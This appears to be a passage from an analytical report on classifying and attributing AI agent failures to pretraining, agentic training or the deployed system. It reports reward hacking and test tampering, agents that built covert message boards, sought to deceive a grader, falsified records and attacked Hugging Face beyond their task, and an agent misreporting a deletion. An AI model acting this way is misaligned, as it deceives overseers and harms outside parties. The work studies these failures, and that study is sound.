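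When a group of agents suppresses a correct minority, the weakness may be inherited from the underlying model, even though the failure looks agent-specific because it requires a group. Models also give up correct answers in chat when a user disagrees. A tester could show one model its own correct answer, followed by written objections attributed to colleagues. If the model gave way as often as it does in a real debate, the debate would be adding only more participants for it to agree with.

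### Who caused the failure?

Blame is hard to assign from a log because the same log can fit several explanations. In the case of the executor and the replanner, the replanner rejected a right answer, but the executor may have given it too little evidence, and the designer set no limit on rejections.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can identify which agent and which step caused a failure. Its Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

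The dataset defines a decisive error by what would happen if someone corrected it. For agent *i* and step *t* in a failed run,

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if correcting the agent's action at that step makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise.

If several errors are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause. The definition also assumes that the later steps are corrected. Taken literally, it therefore makes the first mistake in almost any run decisive, even a harmless one. The experts instead looked for the most serious mistake, which they judged by reading the logs, without rerunning anything.

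GPT-4o tried to reproduce their labels by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The table averages the published results over both types of system, and over runs where GPT-4o did and did not have the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
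| Random guess | 21% | 12% |
| Whole log at once | 54% | 9% |
| One step at a time | 32% | 14% |
| Repeated halving | 41% | 14% |

The best method for finding the agent was clearly better than guessing, but no method was much better than guessing at finding the step. For the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on steps fell almost to zero. Two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better than GPT-4o. Current models handle long texts much better, so these figures are probably too low for them. But a stronger judge would still be scored against labels that the experts found hard to assign.

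The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. In one system, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve, but it isn't enough for someone investigating a single accident.

Judges also disagree about what kind of failure occurred. Ma and colleagues gave several models the same outputs, correct answers and definitions. In one output, a system apologised that its tools couldn't determine which country a politician came from. One judge classified this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. Both labels are defensible, since the system replied but gave no answer, and the definitions don't specify which of these matters more.

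Some disagreement comes from missing information instead. One run repeated the correct answer in an endless review loop and never delivered it. A judge who sees only the text may call this a success because the correct answer is there, but the system's records show that the run never finished.

### Changing one step and running it again

Replaying a run tests a claim of blame directly. The tester restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, changes that step, and lets the agents continue freely. Because agents behave differently from run to run, the tester has to do this many times, and also rerun from the same state with the original step in place. The effect of the step is then

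*P*(success with the step changed) − *P*(success with the step unchanged).

Suppose the executor returns the right answer, the replanner rejects it, and the run fails. The tester makes the replanner accept the answer in 20 reruns and keeps the rejection in another 20. If 18 of the first group succeed and only 3 of the second, the rejection very probably caused the failure. If both groups mostly fail, something else caused it, even if the rejection looks like an obvious mistake in the log.

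Serval's ledger experiment, which put a wrong count into one of the model's own answers, worked in a similar way. Jha and colleagues changed the order of an investigation so that the paths from symptoms to causes came first, without adding any information. Agents were then right in most runs 14 to 70% more often, depending on the model. The order was therefore part of the cause of the failures, though no single step in the original logs may have looked like a mistake.

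By contrast, a log can show only which errors tend to come before others. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, agents were 1.62 times as likely as expected to ignore a correction after agreeing too early. But the reverse order also occurred, and a hard question could have caused both errors.

Replays require many runs, and a tester can't restore the original state if an agent has sent an email or a website has changed since. Replays can also miss two errors that would each have ruined the run, because correcting only one still leaves the other. Removal tests can miss redundant tools for the same reason, since one tool can still do the job when the other is removed.

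The deadlock between the purchasing and budget agents has the opposite problem. The run would have succeeded if either agent had gone ahead without confirmation, so both refusals are decisive even though both agents followed their instructions. Under the rule that the earliest decisive error is the cause, the blame would fall on whichever agent refused first.

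## Failures learned by training a model as an agent

Replaying a run can show which step made it fail, but not how the agent came to favour that step. The removal and substitution tests can't show this either, because they treat the model as a finished product to which developers add tools. Developers now also train models while the models are using tools, so some habits in the weights come from the model's earlier work as an agent.

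This training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times in a harness with tools, and a grader scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The adjusted weights remain even if someone later runs the model without the tools.

Suppose a model learned to alter the tests that check its work while being trained as a coding agent. In chat it has no test file to alter, so a removal test would make the failure look specific to agents. If another model in the same harness left the tests alone, a substitution test would suggest that the failure comes from the model. Both results are correct, but neither shows that the model learned the habit from that training.

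### How training rewards cheating

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as its designers meant. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a simple example in which a user asks for a function that checks whether one list contains another, and supplies three tests that the code has to pass. The model writes a function with the right name that only ends the program and reports success. When the first test calls the function, the program stops, and the grader detects no failed test.

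This hack takes a single reply and no tools, so reward hacking as such isn't specific to agents. Tools give a model more ways to do it, and training can make even a rare hack common if honest work seldom succeeds. Let *q* be the share of attempts that use a hack, *s* the success rate of the hack, and *h* the success rate of honest attempts. The share of rewarded attempts that are hacks is then

*qs* ÷ (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*h*)

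If a model tries a hack in 1% of attempts and the hack works 90% of the time, this gives:

| Success rate of honest attempts | Hacks among rewarded attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0% | 100% |

Training methods differ in how much weight they give each attempt, but none can reward an honest success on an impossible task, so if the model learns anything from that task, it learns to cheat.

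OpenAI describes two such cases in its August 2026 technical report on an attack by its own agents. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had far more access to the machine than anyone intended, used that access to change the time, and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was also rewarded.

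OpenAI searched the records of the training runs that contributed to the incident and found that cheating became more common as the runs went on. In one run, agents also probed the surrounding infrastructure more and more, especially when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says that at this scale it can't easily ensure that every task has an honest solution. A grader also can't penalize every shortcut, because developers often want agents to find efficient ones.

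### Habits that depend on the prompt

A habit learned in training may appear only under certain conditions. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the test. During training, the prompt included an instruction that pointed to this loophole, and both models tampered in nearly every attempt. When the researchers left the instruction out, the tampering almost disappeared. The paper concludes that the behaviour depends on the prompt and isn't deeply ingrained.

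In inoculation prompting, developers permit or even request a hack during training so that the model won't go on to hack in situations where nobody has asked for it. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* describes hacking as good behaviour that helps the developers find weaknesses in their training tasks.

Reward hacking may lead to emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that another remedy, training the model on specially written documents, does not protect against this. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. The result in *Countdown-Code* could therefore mean that the model never formed the habit without the instruction, or that the habit remains and another cue would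 bring it back. A test without that cue would give the same result either way.

The removal test can also miss the role of training when a habit depends on the prompt. Deleting the instruction stops the tampering, so a tester would blame the prompt, but the same instruction may have had much less effect before training. The tester can only measure that difference by comparing the model with its earlier version.

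### One habit and three time horizons

A model's tendency to cheat can make it hard to measure what the model can do. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

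The estimated 50% time horizon depends on how one scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest of the three figures is about level with Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

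To see why the scoring has such a large effect, suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly in three runs, failing honestly in three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore longer than the model's 50% horizon under the first rule, equal to it under the second, and shorter under the third. Long tasks affect the estimate most, and discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of them.

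Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a customer who needs the work done properly, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have done the task without cheating. Leaving those runs out gives a fair estimate only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't do. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are disproportionately on tasks it can do, and the estimate is too high.

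METR's evaluation doesn't show how the model acquired this tendency. Training on faulty tasks is a plausible source, but METR also believes that the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat. So even if a model learned to cheat in training, a measured rate of cheating applies only to the harness used.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit a given software vulnerability. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

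About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared server that supplied their software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who worked from OpenAI's offices to examine the incident for METR, report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

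#### The tasks and the scoring

The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever answered correctly. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is strong evidence that hard or impossible tasks led agents to the board, although part of the effect may be due to how long the agents worked. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and an agent with an unsolvable task has no reason to stop early.

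The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If they are right, about 70 or more of the tasks with a recorded correct answer must have been solved in other ways, possibly including cheating.

The attack went against the instructions, which told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had also read the paper describing the test and concluded that the grader would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it and they could have submitted the flags for full marks.

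The two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think information about the grader mattered more. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough, because the investigators didn't check the labels in detail and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident.

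#### Shared channels and access

The board required a server that many agents could write to. In May and June, agents had used an earlier version of it through login details that OpenAI had given all of them. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack. There is no comparable group of agents that never found the board, so we can't tell how many would have attacked Hugging Face by themselves. Even so, the failure that led to the breach of Hugging Face's defences arose partly from interaction between agents.

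In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also replaced the simpler prompts it uses in research with the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product. It reports that this could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task to less than a hundredth of its previous level. This is good evidence that the deployed system determines whether such behaviour appears. The experiments don't show whether the harness or the prompt was responsible, since both changed. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it had stopped running the main model from the incident on July 25.

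An unplanned removal test was less encouraging. On July 6, after agents had overloaded the server, OpenAI replaced it with a clean one, which erased the messages, and stopped giving new agents the shared login. By July 8, agents had started at least two new boards by different methods, using other channels the server still offered.

#### The model's habits

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, and a substitution test would require the number launched on each model to compare their failure rates. Without those numbers, the split doesn't show that the research model was to blame. If 95% of the agents given these tasks ran on the research model, the two models would have been equally likely to join the attack.

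There is better evidence that training contributed. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During that training, some agents learned to leave messages for each other in places not meant for communication. The overall rate of such messages stayed fairly constant in the run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as passing on data an agent wasn't supposed to share, became much more common. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training with an official collaboration tool, but confirming this would require an experiment that left out the collaboration training.

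The way the agents restarted their board in July is less clear evidence of a learned habit. While searching the server for useful code, the agent that founded the main board noticed that it could create folders. It used folder names to ask for help only hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible. That looks more like a rediscovery than a practised routine. However, other agents understood the messages and began to reply almost at once.

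Reward hacking alone doesn't easily explain why agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, since a model that had learned only to raise its own score should have refused. A trained habit of cooperation would explain it, but many volunteers also thought their tasks could no longer succeed, so they had little to lose by helping.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised the attack as out of scope, and that ethical doubts very rarely stopped them. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agents' written reasoning contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion, made soon after the incident, that the models might not have considered their work cheating. At least one agent called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. For most of the others, the problem was not misunderstanding the task's limits. This resembles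 the gap between what models refuse to do in text and what they do through tool calls.

Together, the reports support the view that unsolvable tasks partly caused the search for loopholes and that the shared channel partly explains the scale of the attack. There is also good evidence that training strengthened the relevant habits, but it comes only from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model, did not investigate how its behaviour arose in training, and did not verify OpenAI's account.

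### Three origins instead of two

Attributing a failure to "the model" or "the agentic layer" doesn't say enough about a case like this, because a flawed training task and a flawed body of text can leave similar habits in the weights but need different repairs. It is more informative to distinguish three origins:

- **Pretraining**, with any later training on plain conversation. A model reads many accounts of people cheating on tests, and may imitate them.
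- **Training to act**, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions with tools.
- **The deployed system**, meaning everything the finished model meets in use, including its tasks, tools, permissions and other agents.

A single failure can have several origins. Pretraining may enable a model to come up with a hack, training it to act may make the hack frequent, and a permissive system may let the hack do damage. As with the model and layer earlier, it would be a mistake to try to divide the failure among its origins in shares that add up to 100%.

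The package server shows that one component can also belong under two origins. In July it was part of the system the agents were working in. But agents had been using it as a message board since May, during training runs, and OpenAI says the research model's own training overlapped with that period. The server could therefore have contributed to a habit during training and to the opportunity to act on it in July.

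Each origin calls for a different comparison:

| Origin | Comparison | Who can usually make it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed system | Same model, with one part of the system changed | Anyone who can run the model |
| Training to act | Model before and after this training, in the same system | The developer, or anyone if both versions are public |
| Pretraining | Models trained on different text, with the rest of their training the same | Almost only the developer |

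Outsiders can make the first comparison with many commercial models, but the second requires an earlier version of the model, which companies rarely release. Suppose developers A and B each release a model that cheats in 20% of runs, and the two models behave identically in every test. Before they were trained to act as agents, A's model cheated in 1% of runs and B's in 19%. Outsiders can't discover this difference from the released models alone. Yet A should repair its training tasks, while B should look at what its model learned before that training.

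Even when both versions of a model are available, the earlier one may cheat less only because it isn't skilled enough to find a loophole. A fair test would include loopholes that both versions can easily use, and would count attempts as well as successes. The earlier version also has to be able to follow instructions, so it can't be a model that has only been pretrained.

OpenAI's records of behaviour during training come closest to such a comparison. A rate that rises over a run suggests that training strengthened the habit. But the published figures cover only part of the training, so they don't show how often the model would have cheated at the start. Agents in training also found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet from May onwards, so some of the increase may reflect new opportunities rather than a learned preference.

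Clues in an agent's reasoning are even harder to interpret. Agents on the board put great effort into falsifying the records of their actions but made no apparent effort to hide their reasoning, although a grader who read the records could have read the reasoning too. Wijk and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the model that graders ignore its reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. They also mention that the agents could have picked up the idea during the task from the paper on ExploitGym, in which case it would not have come from training the model to act.

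METR wants outside investigators to have much more access after serious incidents, including running the models involved and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Searching the data could show that training had rewarded a particular hack, which would largely explain a habit even without an earlier version of the model. It would not show that the model would have behaved differently without those rewards, so METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and measuring what changes. Such experiments would be expensive for a large model, but researchers can do them with small open ones.

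The first two origins may also become harder to tell apart. OpenAI plans to add material on the safe behaviour of agents to its pretraining data, and to filter out model-generated text that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour. If records of one model's hacks entered the next model's pretraining data, the new model could learn the habit before ever using a tool. Comparing versions of the new model would then correctly trace the habit to pretraining, even though an earlier model had first learned it by acting.

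## Choosing what a catalogue of agent failures includes

Most people who compile catalogues of agent failures can't compare a model with its earlier versions, so they have to decide what to include without knowing where every failure came from. Four rules cover most of the options:

- The strict rule includes a failure only if it is impossible without some part of the agentic layer.
- The contribution rule also includes inherited failures to which the layer adds something, as Microsoft's taxonomy does.
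- The full rule includes every failure an agent can suffer.
- The builder's rule includes only what the people who build the system can repair without changing the model.

Under the builder's rule, swapping one rented model for another doesn't count as a repair. Most builders can make such a swap, so if it counted, the rule would include any failure that some other model avoids.

The table applies the rules to six failures from earlier sections.

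| Failure | Strict | Contribution | Full | Builder's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented melting point damages equipment | No, models invent figures in chat too | Yes, a tool acts on the figure | Yes | Partly, a temperature limit protects the equipment but the figure is still false |
| Agent deletes a table instead of one record | No as a misreading, yes as an over-broad permission | Yes | Yes | Yes, with narrower permissions or a confirmation step |
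| Poisoned memory | Yes, it needs a memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, by checking what enters the memory |
| Impostor agent | Yes, it needs other agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, with unique identifiers |
| Refusal in text but not in tool calls | No, models also go along with harmful requests in chat | Yes, tool descriptions make refusals rarer | Yes | Partly, by blocking forbidden calls |
| Endless loop | Yes, it needs a control loop | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a limit on steps |

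The contribution rule and the full rule give the same result for all six. They would give different results for an agent that gets a date wrong in answer to a history question, because the layer adds nothing to that mistake. The strict rule leaves out the damaged equipment and the broken refusal, even though a builder can do something about both. Whether it includes the deleted table depends on how the catalogue's compiler words the entry.

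### Which rule suits which use

A company that has already tested its chat assistant can use the strict rule to find tests it has not needed before, such as one for impostor agents. It should also repeat some of its old tests with tools, because a model that refuses a request in chat may still act on it as an agent. The contribution rule shows which tests to repeat.

Incident records need the full rule. Someone who opens a record for a deleted table knows what was lost but usually not why. Under the strict rule, they would have to run a removal test before deciding whether to file the incident, and incidents nobody had time to investigate would be left out of the statistics.

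The builder's rule produces a list of repairs, which is what an engineering team wants, but readers may assume that a failure missing from the list has been solved. For example, a permission check can't stop hidden text in a CV from getting the applicant a favourable verdict, so the list may omit that failure. The company needs to know about it when deciding whether to use the system.

The builder's rule presupposes whether the builder or the model's developer is responsible, which a regulator has to decide. The strict rule would cover an impostor agent but not an overheated furnace, a distinction that makes little sense for people the furnace could injure. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI treats most agent risks as familiar ones in new forms. On that view, a regulator that already has rules for AI products can use the contribution rule to extend them. A regulator with no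 existing rules needs the full list.

### OWASP's two lists

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), an open-source community of security specialists, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. It called them the "unique risks" of autonomous agents, which suggests it followed the strict rule. The project also kept its older list for language-model applications and published its 2026 edition in August.

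The agentic and language-model lists overlap a good deal. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), the example of "agent goal hijack" is an attack in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data. This is prompt injection, the first entry on the language-model list. The agentic list also includes memory poisoning. The language-model list has an entry for weaknesses in retrieval, which, according to SC Media, covers AI memory and attackers who poison what a system retrieves.

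The clearest overlap is excessive agency, which SC Media describes as giving a system more functionality, permissions or autonomy than it needs. A model without tools or permissions can't have this problem, so the strict rule would put it on the agentic list. OWASP's agentic list has two closely related entries, "tool misuse" and "identity and privilege abuse", but excessive agency itself is on the language-model list. It fits on that older list, which covers applications built on language models and not just models on their own, because many of those applications have tools.

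Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 ranking to third in 2026, as ReversingLabs notes. The rise doesn't establish that losses are now concentrated in autonomy, although CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* calls it the clearest signal that they are. CyberSaint reports that 7,714 recorded incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a community vote for the rest, so the votes alone could have moved the entry up. A count of incidents also doesn't measure losses. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, draws the more modest conclusion that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk.

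The overlap does little harm to someone who uses both lists, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has expanded the links from the language-model list to the agentic one. It matters more to someone who builds agents and reads only the agentic list. Judging by the names, an endless loop fits best under "unbounded consumption" and an invented melting point under "misinformation", and both entries are on the language-model list.

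### Separate labels for source, behaviour and harm

Overlaps also arise when a list mixes different kinds of categories. *AgentDoG*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, criticises lists that put prompt injection next to unauthorised access, since prompt injection is a method of attack and unauthorised access is a possible result. It instead labels each failure by where the risk came from (eight sources), how the agent misbehaved (eleven failure modes) and what harm resulted (ten kinds). These 29 labels can describe 880 combinations, far more than a flat list could practically name.

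The separation between harms and agent behaviour is hard to maintain. *AgentDoG* describes unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a form of agent behaviour a page later. Both descriptions are defensible because, as Avižienis and colleagues explained in 2004, the failure of one part is a fault in the larger system.

The source label is the least useful of the three for deciding what is specific to agents. Hallucinations and wrong choices of tool share the source "Inherent Agent or LLM Failures", although a model in chat can hallucinate but has no tools to choose from. The deleted table would get the same source label. No source label covers its other two defects, the broad permission and the missing confirmation, so a builder who looked only at the source would blame the model. One of the failure modes, "unconfirmed or over-privileged action", does cover the permission. But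 "flawed planning or reasoning" also fits the deleted table, because its definition includes misreading what the user wants.

An impostor agent also fits poorly, because the sources are the user, the environment, tools and the agent's own reasoning, with no category for other agents. Someone would have to classify the impostor as a tool or as misleading information.

### Bug reports and complaints

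A catalogue can also start from what people have already reported, in which case its contents depend on who does the reporting. Shah and colleagues worked from bug reports and code changes. They sorted their sample into 34 types of fault in four groups, whose published totals add up to 370 rather than 385:

| Group | Faults |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 |
| Reasoning and control | 86 |
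| Context and memory | 67 |
| Tools and integration | 62 |

The largest group of faults includes clashing software versions, faulty displays and errors in documentation. Shah and colleagues say these faults aren't intrinsic to an agent's reasoning. Strange behaviour by agents accounts for only about 7% of the recorded symptoms.

If the baseline is a model on its own, the strict rule includes faults like these that aren't specific to agents. A harness that won't install on Windows counts as an agent failure because it can't happen without a harness, yet any program can fail to install. Keeping such faults out requires a second baseline, ordinary software, and a rule that the failure must be absent from both.

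Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers, and 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. That is encouraging, though some of the developers had contributed to the projects that supplied the faults. Respondents suggested adding more on coordination between agents.

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) compared 1,196 failures from GitHub with 397 from research papers. They excluded model risks that involve no workflow or tools, but included a category for conditions inherited from the model and its training. That category accounts for 30% of the failures in papers and 6% of those on GitHub, while failures of external tools and interfaces account for 3% in papers and 26% on GitHub. Someone who read only papers would therefore think agents inherit far more of their failures from the model than someone who read only bug reports would. Li and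 colleagues note that neither source gives the true frequencies.

They also label failures "agentic" if the agent's own avoidable behaviour was responsible and "non-agentic" if outside conditions were. An invented argument in a tool call is agentic, and an unavailable service is non-agentic. The labels are easy to misread because they don't show whether the same model would have made the same mistake in chat.

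Users report different things from developers. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit posts about agents that behaved in ways their users didn't expect. They excluded outages and plain lack of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. Their taxonomy, MANDATE, began with 120 posts that one researcher had selected by hand. A language model then searched larger samples for missing categories, which added six and brought the total to 23. A classifier used the taxonomy to label 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

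The most common complaint, at 15.4% of the failures, was that an agent kept running without making progress, followed by ignored instructions (13.0%) and departures from the expected plan (11.5%). The taxonomy also includes agents that give in to the user against the evidence, a failure already well known from chat. It has no category for poisoned memories or impostor agents, which is unsurprising because users would rarely see either.

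These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom judged five categories. Fifteen of the 17 asked about agents that give in to the user had experienced it, compared with 1 of the 14 asked about exposed information. Across all categories, how often participants had experienced a failure had almost no correlation with how often it came up on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03). Participants also rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, so a catalogue built from complaints could miss some of the worst ones.

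### What to count and how to label it

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) argues that errors, harms and risks are not interchangeable units. One deleted table could count as one incident, three defects or a thousand lost records. The paper also recommends that each category state how much autonomy the agent had when the failure occurred, since a user who approves every step can intervene in ways a sleeping user can't.

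The unit a catalogue counts can affect its findings. Li and colleagues split each bug report into fragments with a single fault before labelling them. They labelled only ten of their 1,196 GitHub failures "mixed", meaning that the agent and outside conditions both contributed. The number is probably low partly because the splitting separates causes that acted together. If the unit were the whole incident, the deleted table would count as mixed.

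Whether to allow several labels is a related choice. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents that repair faulty computer services, puts each of 1,948 failures into one class by the first rule it meets. The descriptions overlap, however:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent never declared the repair finished | 317 |
| It changed a setting it had no permission to change | 448 |
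| The repair didn't last | 782 |
| It declared success too early | 756 |

These add up to 2,303, so many failures fit more than one description. If each failure gets one label, the shares add up to 100% but depend on the order of the rules. Mittal and colleagues allowed several labels, and 35% of the posts with a failure received more than one. That keeps more information but makes the shares harder to compare with another catalogue's.

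A long list of categories with clear boundaries can be easier to apply consistently than a short one without them. In a pilot by Li and colleagues, agreement between coders was only about 0.3 to 0.4 on Cohen's kappa. After the team refined the definitions, two people working independently reached 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the label. For failures from papers, they agreed more on which of 65 types a failure belonged to (0.72) than on which of five stages of the work it came from (0.61). For failures from GitHub, they agreed slightly more on the stage.

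MANDATE's coders reached an agreement of 0.71 on 95 posts, but the classifier had already picked out 70 of those as failures. When the classifier applied a label, it was usually right, with an average precision of 0.95, but it missed about a third of the labels that people had applied, so the count of 6,623 is probably too low. None of these scores can show that the categories are useful, because people can also agree perfectly when they sort failures in a useless way, such as by day of the week.

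A general catalogue may also omit what matters most in a particular system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a taxonomy of failures in one project's experimental runs. The early version lacked the failures that dominated those runs, even though public taxonomies covered related categories. It recommends building categories from one's own records, but says the evidence for this method is thin. A public list is still a sensible place to start, because a team's records can't contain failures that haven't happened to it yet.

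### Failures that turned up without a list

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email, persistent memory, a chat server and the ability to run commands. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail in any way they liked.

In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually offered to reset the whole email account and asked the researcher to confirm first. It then wiped its local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. But the email was still on the server, and the owner had to reinstall the agent's mail.

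The catalogues already covered parts of this case. MANDATE has a category for agents that misreport what they have done, and Bryan and colleagues imagined an agent that empties a database to make room for new entries. The catalogues did not cover the way these parts combined. For example, *AgentDoG* has a label for acting without enough confirmation, but this agent got confirmation from somebody with no authority over the account.

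Another case is harder to classify. An agent had published researchers' names without their consent, and one of them rejected every remedy it offered. The agent's concessions grew from removing the names to deleting its memory, then revealing files, and finally agreeing to leave the server. The nearest category is probably giving in to the user, but that doesn't capture how each rejected concession led to a larger one. Shapira and colleagues suspect that post-training for helpfulness made this possible. If they are right, the weakness comes from the underlying model, and the agentic layer determined how much the agent could concede.

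The paper's stated focus is on failures that arise specifically from the agentic layer, and not on "hallucinations in isolation", but it also includes model flaws that have consequences for real users. That moves from the strict rule to the contribution rule. Applying either rule would require comparing the agent with the bare model, which the study did not do. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 inside the OpenClaw framework, and nobody gave the same requests to those models without the framework.

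The comparison would be easy for some of the cases. One agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked for that instead. A tester could paste the email into a chat window and make both requests. If the model did the same there, the failure would be inherited. Another agent announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but kept replying, and Shapira and colleagues already describe that failure as partly inherited.

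The study can't show whether differences between the Kimi agents and the Claude agents came from their models, because the two groups were on different servers and received different requests. Even agents with the same model and owner could behave differently. When a researcher asked two Claude agents to move a file, one did it and the other refused.

None of this undermines the study's stated aim of showing that such failures can happen. One real case is enough to show that and to justify a catalogue entry, but not to label the entry "agent-specific".

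Shapira and colleagues also distinguish contingent failures, which better engineering could fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different kind of design. They count prompt injection as fundamental. A builder could use the distinction to decide which failures to fix and which to treat as reasons to give an agent less access.

### Objections to any of these choices

One objection to the strict rule is that "novel" goes out of date. If the baseline is "chatbots", memory poisoning stops being specific to agents once chatbots have memories, even though the attack hasn't changed. The label stays correct if the baseline is instead a model that answers a single prompt with no tools or stored notes. So a claim that a failure needs a certain part of the layer doesn't go out of date if the entry names that part and the baseline.

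Claims about what people have observed, or how often, need a date. In Mittal and colleagues' data, the share of complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% in about 18 months, while complaints about agents that run too long, stop early or waste resources rose. Claims that the layer amplifies a failure also need a date, because they depend on the model.

A second objection is that separate lists leave gaps. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST, the taxonomy for teams of agents, to agents that work alone. It drops the failure of disobeying one's role as not applicable to a single agent. But MANDATE records 52 reports of agents stepping outside their role. In one of them, a user wanted only advice, and the agent began rewriting the work. A company that used MAST for its teams and the adapted list for its single agents would have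 nowhere to file that report.

A good safeguard against this is to try filing a fixed set of cases, such as the six in the table above, using both lists. Any case that fits neither list reveals a gap. Cross-references wouldn't have prevented the problem, because they can only link entries that exist, but they are useful when one event fits both lists.

Full lists avoid such gaps but can make failures specific to agents hard to find. A reader who sorted the fault study's entries by frequency would go through 72 faults in software dependencies and installation before reaching most of the faults specific to agents. The catalogue can still include those 72 faults if each entry names the part of the layer it requires, because a tester can then filter for failures that need a second agent.

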